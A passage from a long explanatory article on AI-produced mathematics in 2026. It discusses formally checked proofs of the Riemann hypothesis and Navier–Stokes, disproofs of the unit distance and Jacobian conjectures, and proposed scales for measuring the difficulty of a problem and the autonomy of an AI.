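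Human reading isn't a perfect standard either. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were still only "99%" sure of it. In 2003, Hales started a project to have a computer check the proof, and he finished it in 2014. Someone who trusts refereed papers therefore has little reason to reject the Riemann proof as less certain.

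Mathematicians can also get much of what they need from a proof without reading it. Many published results depend on the Riemann hypothesis being true, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* points out. Mathematicians can now state those results without that condition, even if they don't understand any of Alpöge's code.

The strongest reason for dissatisfaction is that most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A Lean certificate confirms the hypothesis but leaves them to find the new ideas themselves.

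Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude completed a formalisation in eleven days. Buzzard compiled and checked the code, then said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. His remark is easier to accept for Fermat than for Riemann, because people had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis did at least turn a widely held belief into a theorem.

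Much of the disagreement is about what "proof" means, since both sides can accept the results of the checks. Alpöge has a proof if that means a valid chain of steps from accepted axioms, but he does not yet have one if somebody must also understand it. People may understand it fairly soon, because unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. The stricter definition is reasonable for a journal or a prize but less useful for measuring an AI system, because the system's score would then depend on how quickly people worked through its output.

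### What the checkers leave to people

Formal checking removes most of the dispute about correctness if experts vet the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to examine only one line and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines of proof. Formal checking also lets the people running a benchmark such as FrontierMath Erdős accept long proofs without hiring referees. It saves less work when the definitions are new or complicated, as the Yang–Mills committee found, and none on a paper that accompanies the code.

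A computer check doesn't establish that a proof is new, because a kernel will accept a copied proof as readily as an original one. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it used many ideas that people had already toyed with but hadn't put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. The checkers accepted both proofs, and it took a specialist to suggest that one might contain more new mathematics.

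Lean can list every theorem a proof depends on, but not the people whose ideas inspired it. Douglas and colleagues had to know the literature to discover that OpenAI's submission hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind its Yang–Mills construction. Such an omission doesn't weaken the theorem, but it can make an AI system look more original than it is.

A count of verified theorems is also a poor measure of importance. In the Fermat project, Claude's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems but did not use 800 of them in the final proof.

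## How difficult and how important a result is

The 30,300 theorems in the Fermat project can't all have been equally hard or equally important. A problem can be hard for people but easy for a machine, or the other way round, and neither kind of difficulty is a measure of how much the answer matters to the field.

The cycle double cover conjecture was much harder for people than for AI. It says that every network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The problem had been open for about 50 years. In July 2026, according to the newsletter writer Alberto (2026), someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, to spend at least eight hours on it, and the model returned a proof after one hour. By contrast, Guth solved his problem in First Proof, but all four AI systems failed it.

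A problem can also be hard for machines without being very important. Some mathematicians look for ways to write a whole number as a sum of three cubes, with negative numbers allowed. The number 29 is easy (3³ + 1³ + 1³), but the known solution for 42 uses 17-digit numbers. In his interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt says that doubling the computing power yields solutions for a few more numbers, and that people disagree about how much this counts as progress. An important discovery needn't be very hard for people, either. Litt says mathematics often advances because somebody works through an example and notices an odd property, which can depend more on time than on brilliance.

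Still, important theorems tend to be harder. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes a test of a small theorem-proving model on 8,539 formal theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The model proved 38.1% of a random selection but only 8.2% of the theorems that people had singled out, for example by naming them. It proved 17.5% of a comparison group from the same areas with statements of similar size, so longer statements or harder subjects don't fully explain the gap.

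### Time, attempts and money

Researchers often measure a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to solve it. Litt doesn't like this measure. Students at the IMO have about an hour and a half per problem, but he thinks many professional mathematicians would take longer, because they would be less motivated and would spend time on methods that contests never require. The measure could therefore rate the same problem as harder for a professional than for a student.

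The human solving time also depends on which experts you ask and what they already know. The unit distance conjecture was 80 years old when an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, thinks the same group could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group or tell them to look for a counterexample. The human solving time could therefore be counted as 80 years from when the conjecture was posed, or as a modest team effort from when such a group starts looking for a counterexample.

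The number of years a problem has been open is easy to look up but includes years when nobody worked on it. Counting serious attempts is better, though they may all have gone in the wrong direction. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. Thomas Bloom adds that most of them had probably tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. Those attempts are good evidence that a proof was hard to find, but much weaker evidence that a counterexample was.

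Computing cost is the easiest of these measures to record. OpenAI said that the tokens (units of text) needed to solve its ten August problems would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, an average of about $200 each. That figure describes one system at one time, and a better or cheaper model would make the same problems look easier. The cost is also hard to predict. Litt says that computational number theorists can extrapolate the growth in computing power to predict fairly accurately when a problem will become solvable, but this works only when they already have a method and just need to run it for longer.

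### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives almost 2n, because each interior point has four nearest neighbours.

The same grid gives more pairs if you count a longer distance. Each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5, since 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid by a factor of five, those distances become 1, and the number of pairs is close to 6n. As the grid grew, Erdős chose distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more and more ways. His count grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

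The OpenAI model found arrangements that reach n^(1+ε) for a fixed ε. In the mathematicians' simplified version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is far too small to notice in any drawing but enough to disprove the conjecture.

The construction starts by treating the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are many larger number systems of this kind, called number fields, and each has a degree that measures how large it is. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number field and use more and more of its points. Will Sawin shows that this gives the same bound as before, whichever field you choose, so an expert who tried it would have had no reason to think that the field mattered. The AI instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and increased the degree of the field. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked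 for a counterexample and considered increasing the degree, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

### Gowers's hint sequences

Timothy Gowers runs a research group at Cambridge that studies what makes a mathematical problem difficult. In his comments on the unit distance result, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of text.

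Gowers imagines a book of hints in which the most useful hints have the shortest codes. For example, "look for a counterexample" might be 0 and "look for a proof" might be 1, so each would be one bit long. An expert could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. Gowers therefore suggests a score closer to 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof after reading the hints. If an expert needs 50,000 steps after a 5-bit hint, or 1,000 steps after a 20-bit hint, the scores are 50,032 and 1,049,576. The score with the shorter hint is the better measure of how hard the proof is to find.

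Some short hints are also very surprising. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it, so the hint "look for a counterexample" would have been worth more than one bit to him. In information theory, learning that something is true gives you four bits if you thought it had a one in sixteen chance of being true.

For the unit distance disproof, the hints might go like this:

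1. Look for a counterexample.
2. A similarly general hint sends the expert back to Erdős's grid. From there, it is natural to treat the points as numbers and try other number systems.
3. Use number fields of increasing degree, but keep the prime ideals (which play the part of prime numbers) within a fixed size.

Sawin suggested the third hint and thought an expert would probably still need more help after it. Gowers, who admits to "speculating wildly", has the impression that the whole sequence would be fairly short, because many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. He also guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on the related distinct distances problem would need a much longer sequence, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

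This comparison helps explain his first reaction. He misheard the news, thought the AI had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he had expected a proof to need a major new idea but could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this happened. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, says that it went through a vast range of ideas quickly, then worked quite methodically once it had found the crucial one.

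Even so, Gowers says that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the journal had asked for his quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". His reasons concern the result more than the length of the hints. The problem was famous in his field, and he considered it the first such problem that an AI had solved without human intervention after receiving it. Alon also praises the surprising answer and the elegant use of number theory. A proof can deserve publication in a top journal even if the right hint would have helped someone find it years earlier.

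The main practical difficulty with Gowers's measure is that an expert can't forget a proof and try again with different hints, though you can reset a machine to do this. *What makes a theorem interesting?* gave the same small model up to three lemmas from each real proof, and the model's overall success rate rose from 13.2% to 22.8%. For the singled-out theorems, the rate rose from 7.3% to 15.9%. The model still failed on most of them, so missing lemmas were only part of the difficulty.

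### Runge's horizon

Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, proposes a measure of difficulty for a particular machine. His machine, M, consists of an AI model, a library of known mathematics and tools such as Lean. It has a limited computing budget, B. For a statement T, he defines

p_M(T | B) = the probability that M proves T within budget B.

The machine's horizon is the set of all statements for which this probability is at least some chosen threshold, p. The definition needs a budget because a program with unlimited time could eventually find a proof of every provable statement by listing all possible proofs.

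Suppose each attempt costs $10 and the attempts are independent. If M succeeds with probability s on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰⁰. For three theorems and a threshold of 50%, the horizon looks like this:

| Theorem | Chance with $10 | Chance with $1,000 | Within the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Over 99.9% | With either budget |
| B | 5% | 99.4% | Only with $1,000 |
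| C | 0.01% | 1% | With neither |

Theorem C would enter the horizon after about 6,900 attempts, which would cost $69,000. If the threshold were 99.9%, Theorem B would fall outside the horizon even with the larger budget.

M must not have already learned a proof of T, because then it could just reproduce it. M might have a 100% chance of proving Theorem C with $10 for this reason alone. Runge also requires that people already know T is true. Otherwise, if M failed, we couldn't tell whether T was too hard to prove or false.

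These two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because most known theorems are in the training data. Someone would have to train M without T, its proofs or any later work that reveals the main idea. Removing too much would deprive M of tools that any mathematician would have. Theorems proved after M's training are easier to exclude, but there are fewer of them. As in First Proof, asking M to prove T also reveals that T is true, which Gowers would count as a hint.

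Estimating the probabilities also takes many attempts. If M fails all three attempts at T, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 63%, using a one-sided 95% limit, so we can't tell whether T is inside a 50% horizon for a budget of one attempt. Attempts also may not be independent, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

We also can't measure the horizon by counting the theorems inside it, because it contains infinitely many trivial ones, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. Somebody has to choose a sample of statements worth proving. Runge acknowledges that his unit for the budget, the Mathematical Research Compute Unit, still needs a precise definition.

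Runge would use the same probabilities to measure importance. Once a year, the machine would learn from new publications, and researchers would measure how much its chances of proving other theorems had improved. If learning the proof of Theorem B raised the machine's chance of proving Theorem C from 1% to 60%, B would be important in this sense. A paper that made an old subject much clearer to people might not change the probabilities at all. Runge accepts this and wants his measure to complement peer review.

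*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) offers another starting point for measuring a theorem's importance or interest by dividing the complexity of its simplest proof by the complexity of its statement. A short question with no short answer would score highly. This fails if "complexity" means Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can search all possible proofs until it finds one for a given statement, so the simplest proof is never much more complex than the statement. A useful version would have to count the time spent searching, as Gowers and Runge both do. Even then, a famous question that turned out to have a short answer, as the Jacobian conjecture did, would get a low score.

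### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes the coordinates of a point and uses addition and multiplication to produce the coordinates of another point. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture says that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the process. In one dimension, this is easy to prove, because the determinant is the slope and only a straight line has a constant slope. For example, x = (y − 3)/2 reverses y = 2x + 3. The function y = x² can't be reversed, because it sends both 2 and −2 to 4, but it isn't a counterexample, because its slope varies.

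On 19 July 2026 (20 July by some accounts), Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The first point is the easiest to check, because the three formulas reduce to z, 0 and 0 when x and y are both zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July.

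The Jacobian conjecture was recognized as important long before anyone knew it had such a short counterexample. Stephen Smale, a Fields medallist, included it in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Mathematicians quickly built on the counterexample. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that an infinite family of similar examples followed within a day and a geometric explanation within four days. Gao extends that explanation to every dimension above two.

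The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much harder to find than to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant might have to cancel out. Even three polynomials of the counterexample's degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

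Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that people could check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Tao's post gives such an explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. You can split the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) back into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear one. This is why the map sends three points to the same place. But if you change the cubic slightly, you can still tell which root came from the linear factor, as long as the two factors don't share a root. So the map is reversible within any small enough neighbourhood.

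The remaining step is to find a suitable slice of the space of these pairs that is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. Tao shows that one exists, but says he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

### Does a problem become easier once a machine has solved it?

Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1985. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) derives essentially the same map as Alpöge's using only elementary mathematics. He starts with x + x²y + x³z, which factors, because no reversible map can have such a formula as one of its coordinates. He then makes what seems the simplest choice at each step. This makes the discovery look almost routine, but he had what Gowers calls hints, since his starting point came from a former student's remark about Alpöge's example.

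People who know the answer to a problem can easily underestimate its difficulty, and critics of AI have a particular reason to do so. Litt thinks that looking at the finished proof may be the best way to judge difficulty, but he warns that with AI this leads to moving the goalposts, because someone can always say the proof wasn't so hard after all. Gowers noticed a similar pattern in August. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he wrote that experts are amazed at first, then find that the approach wasn't especially novel and that a human expert could have found it with a small hint. Tsimerman warns against declaring any completed proof obvious.

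But some famous problems had received less of the right kind of attention than their fame suggested. Bloom lists what a good mathematician would have needed to disprove the unit distance conjecture:

- enough interest to spend significant time on it
- a serious intention to disprove it, despite Erdős's belief
- the patience to explore other number fields
- enough knowledge of class field theory, an advanced part of number theory, to finish the job

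If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Litt offers two similar explanations for famous problems with short solutions. Experts may have settled on the wrong answer or approach, or the solution may come from an area most of them don't know. His examples include two proofs by humans, Zeev Dvir's of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's of the sensitivity conjecture. He suspects more such problems will turn up.

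It can be fair to lower an estimate of difficulty after a solution appears, provided the reason was true beforehand, such as that few people had tried to disprove the conjecture. The same reason should lower the estimate equally when the solver is human. The fact that a solution now looks natural is a poor reason. In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, Gowers says that much of the best human mathematics is surprising at first and later comes to seem natural.

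Importance is easier to judge without hindsight, because people can record their opinion before a problem is solved. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and Bloom put the conjecture on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, about a month before OpenAI announced its disproof. A solution can still teach mathematicians less than they had hoped. Bloom thinks the disproof revealed how much number theory can contribute to such questions, but that some geometers may be disappointed because it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

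In his August post, Gowers thought that AI could prove difficult theorems, but that its most impressive results were mostly counterexamples, which reward broad knowledge and a huge number of attempts. He suspected that AI still lacked a "nose" for when to abandon an approach, partly because published proofs leave out the dead ends. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is about how large a set of points can be without containing three in a line. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered trying.

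With the Riemann proof, AI has since proved a theorem at least as famous as any of those counterexamples. It is less clear whether the proof passes Gowers's test of a surprising method, because it adapts an existing strategy and few people yet understand the details.

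## How much of the work the AI did

Levent Alpöge says that he came up with the plan for adapting the existing strategy to the Riemann hypothesis, and that Claude supplied the crucial steps near the end. Headlines that credit AI with the proof leave out the first half of this account, which bears on the AI's autonomy, meaning the share of the choices and ideas that came from the AI rather than from people. A proof can be correct and important whether the AI's autonomy was high or low, so a claim about professional-level AI needs separate evidence about autonomy.

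### Where people contribute

People can contribute to an AI result at six points:

- choosing the problem, as Akhil Mathew did when he suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge
- supplying the approach, which can be a full strategy or a hint as short as "look for a counterexample"
- selecting among outputs, as OpenAI's staff did for some of the first First Proof problems
- repairing gaps and errors
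- checking that the result is correct, new and an answer to the intended question
- writing an account that other people can follow

People who call a result "autonomous" often mean only that nobody helped at one or two of these points. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind harness in which one Gemini-based component proposes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. They credit Aletheia with producing all the mathematics in a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, "without any human intervention". A person prompted it once for each of three types of case, and it solved all three correctly. Its method came from another field, which the mathematicians who had raised the question didn't know well.

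But those mathematicians had raised the question, and they pursued it because an earlier model had solved a special case. They also wrote the final paper, because the team believes only people can take responsibility for one. The project grew out of a wider test in which the AI made no progress on most problems, and people chose this success to write about. "Without any human intervention" fairly describes how Aletheia found the proof, but not the whole project.

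Checking an AI's answers can also be a large human contribution. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system produced 13 Erdős results, but it initially returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a verdict on 200 of them. They rejected 137 and found that another 50 were valid answers to a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Without the graders, only about 6% of the answers readers saw would have been real solutions.

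### Grading the result

Feng and colleagues propose a scale modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, but with separate grades for autonomy and significance.

| Axis | Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | H | Primarily human (secondary AI input) | People produce the core mathematics; any AI help is minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof |
| Autonomy | C | Human-AI collaboration | Both contribute something essential |
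| Autonomy | A | Essentially autonomous | AI produces the core mathematics, and people make no essential intervention |
| Significance | 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or a PhD student's exercise |
| Significance | 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
| Significance | 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable, peer-reviewed research journal |
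| Significance | 3 | Major advance | Among the best typical human results; published in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| Significance | 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance and influence |

Feng and colleagues graded the eigenweights paper A2, their Erdős solutions A0 or A1, and their other four papers C2 or H2. They claimed nothing at level 3 or above. Level 2 covers the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential. They therefore warn the public not to read A2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

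The letter C is nearly as broad. In one of the C2 papers, Aletheia supplied the overall plan for a proof about systems of interacting particles, and two mathematicians worked out the details, sometimes keeping only its statements and proving them themselves. In the other, Aletheia solved an Erdős problem outright, and people then generalised the result, partly in ways another Gemini system had suggested.

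The line between H and C depends on what the human authors could have done without the AI, which is hard to know. One H2 paper needed a bound on certain combinations of numbers. The number theorist Carlo Pagano had proved a bound that was good enough for the application, and some of his colleagues had found variants of his argument. Aletheia found a significantly better bound, which the paper used. The team rated the paper H on the grounds that the AI's part was small and the authors could have supplied it themselves. They could have supplied a bound, but none of them had found one as good as Aletheia's.

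Grades can also change when somebody finds an older solution. The team's earlier paper counted five new Erdős solutions, but the March version of the Aletheia paper counts four. The March version still grades problem 935 as A0 in one place, but elsewhere lists it as a rediscovery of a published result.

### Grading the system

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) grades a system by how much people intervene in its research. He designed the scale for all of science, so in mathematics the "experiments" in the table stand for computations and attempted proofs.

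| Level | Name | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No scientific autonomy | Carries out requested calculations, searches or transformations | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2 | Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research programme and intervene repeatedly |
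| 3 | Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Research-programme autonomy | Formulates smaller questions and investigates them within a broad field | Set the main goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Don't intervene in the discovery process |

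King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, significance and risk, because a Level 3 system might make an important discovery and a Level 5 system might produce trivial or incorrect work. People might also keep a very capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons, which would lower its level but not its capability.

Feng and colleagues don't count who chose the problem, so Aletheia can earn an A for answering a question that people gave it, but on King's scale a system that works on a fixed question can't rise above Level 3. King's scale also includes reliability, which the letter-and-number grades leave out. A result can earn an A2 whether the system usually succeeds or, like Aletheia, fails on most research problems.

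### Choosing what is interesting

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, by Maissam Barkeshli, Michael Douglas and Michael Freedman, sets a higher standard for autonomous discovery. Its first five criteria, which are about producing mathematics, require a system to work in a language open-ended enough to express new ideas, produce proofs that others can verify, recognise whether a theorem is new, propose and prove theorems of its own, and propose new definitions.

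The other five are about judgement. The system has to pick out its few most interesting proposals, explain why it chose them, and produce a research programme, which takes a sense of what is feasible and the taste to evaluate it. Independent tests, including human evaluation, must support its choices. Finally, when the system adds its discoveries to its knowledge and starts again, each round should produce more than the last.

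The reasons needn't be in words. One option is to score a new definition by how much it shortens the mathematics that people or machines have already written:

value = cost of the old library − cost of the definition − cost of the library rewritten with it

Suppose a library is 1,000 symbols long. A definition that takes 20 symbols and shortens the rest to 900 has a value of 1,000 − 20 − 900 = 80. If it shortened the rest only to 985, its value would be −5, and the system should discard it. Other programs use different signals. Minimo, for example, treats a problem as interesting if it can only just solve it.

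A system could score well on such a measure and still produce mathematics that no one finds interesting. Barkeshli and his co-authors therefore distinguish discoveries that the AI rates as interesting from those that people find interesting. They suggest tracking how often people later use a concept that an AI discovered. In spring 2026, they knew of no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except by searching a space that people had defined in advance.

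Applying the criteria also takes judgement. The three researchers had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models rate several discovery systems. The models' answers on whether AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions were no, yes and partly.

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and a rumour

OpenAI says it began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. Its staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents were copies of an unreleased model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B are claims that the equations never break down, while C and D are claims that they can. The staff gave different versions to different groups, so they didn't have to guess which answer was right.

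The staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found that these equations can break down even without an outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution and switched them to a better-trained version of the model. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

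The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and had received this kind of guidance. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

By this account, the agents produced the core mathematics, so the result might rate an A on Feng and colleagues' scale, or a C if the guidance was essential. OpenAI doesn't say whether a group without the shared ideas would also have succeeded, so we can't tell which grade applies. On King's scale, one group working between interventions fits Level 3, but the whole project is closer to Level 2 because people repeatedly changed what the groups were doing. The project fails Barkeshli and his co-authors' test of whether an AI can choose what is interesting, because people supplied the list of problems and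 decided when to concentrate on one.

#### The dispute over unpublished work

The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on fluid equations in a personal capacity. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted the method they were using on the full Navier–Stokes problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's and said that OpenAI's model had solved its Euler problem by totally different means. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's, according to the magazine.

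The two sides also disagree about credit. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI twice asked him to remove Alpöge from a paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it contacted the pair on 6 September to offer a simultaneous release, and it recognises that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

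OpenAI also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The pair had, however, used OpenAI's products. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified data from that use helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" this.

This matters for autonomy because the approach could have come from people even if nobody at OpenAI supplied it. If a model had learned the key idea from the pair's drafts during training, the agents could have reproduced it without their messages showing its source. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". The similar method is weak evidence that it happened, since two groups starting from the same published papers may well reach similar proofs. The Euler proof is different, which is some evidence of independent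 work on that problem only.

OpenAI did learn from the rumour that famous problems might now be within reach. This is a hint in Gowers's terms, and it gives a researcher a much better reason to spend a lot of money on computing.

### The Riemann hypothesis: Alpöge's account

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* quotes Alpöge calling a solution to this problem his dream after he graduated from Harvard in 2014. Ekonomist's *Matematik dünyası bu iddiayı konuşuyor*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the proof took him and Claude about six weeks of intensive work.

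Most of what outsiders know about who did what comes from a four-page note on Alpöge's website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the note. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge thought of replacing that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude determined the chain's length.

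The transformations are called theta lifts. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested setting the chain's length to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. If X were a million, the chain would have 1,000 links. Alpöge's timeline of the work covers October and November, ending on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

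On this account the proof is clearly a C, because Alpöge's substitute and Claude's work on the chain were both essential. It probably fits Level 2 on King's scale, but the note is too short to show how often Alpöge intervened. Claude didn't choose the problem, so the proof fails the same test of interest as Navier–Stokes.

The only evidence for the C is Alpöge's recollection, and he is unsure about part of it. Hindustan Times reports that he based his description of Claude's part on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He also works for the company that makes Claude. Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians in general have an incentive to overstate AI's contribution because it brings publicity. Alpöge's account may be accurate, but the Lean code can't confirm it, since the code would be the same whoever had thought of the chain.

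Claude worked more autonomously on an earlier result from Anthropic, though that result was less important. In August, staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it increased the proportion of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 other copies of itself to vet its approaches, while people did little more than tell it to "keep going". Anthropic says two of its mathematicians then examined the result and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

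This result has a stronger case for an A than the November proof, although it is much less significant. It also comes closer to Level 4 on King's scale, because Claude produced a worthwhile result that nobody had specifically requested. The encouragement still mattered, because each "keep going" was a decision to spend more money on a search that had failed so far.

The table compares the two Millennium results, using OpenAI's and Alpöge's accounts. The grades are provisional.

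| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI staff | Alpöge |
| Supplying the approach | Agents, with guidance from staff; outside influence disputed | Alpöge adapted Stepanov's method; Claude found the length of the chain |
| Selecting among outputs | Staff, with help from Codex | Unclear |
| Repairing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Checking | Lean; human verification incomplete | Lean; experts vetted the formal statement |
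| Writing | OpenAI's system | Lean code only; Alpöge plans to write an explanation |
| Autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | A or C | C |
| Significance (Feng and colleagues) | 4, if the proof holds | 4 |
| Level (King) | 3 for one group, 2 for the whole project | Probably 2 |
| Did the AI choose what was interesting? | No | No |

The significance grades are based on how famous the problems are. Feng and colleagues define level 4 partly by a result's influence, which will take years to judge. Their examples of level 4 are the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture.

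### The Millennium Prize

A $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute wouldn't show how much of a proof an AI produced, because the institute's conditions about publication, waiting and acceptance don't depend on that. A Vice report on an earlier claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis described the two-year wait as time for other mathematicians to form objections.

The institute hadn't decided on a prize for the Riemann proof by early December. Alpöge has released code on his website but no paper, so the two-year wait probably hasn't begun, and an award before December 2028 looks impossible under the usual rules. The institute also wants a proof to be accepted because people understand it. Lean can't provide that understanding, so the explanation Alpöge plans to write may matter as much for the prize as the proof. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, so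 whether its proof would qualify remains open.

An award from the institute would show that Alpöge had met the conditions for a solution, but not that most of the ideas were his.

### Records that would settle a classification

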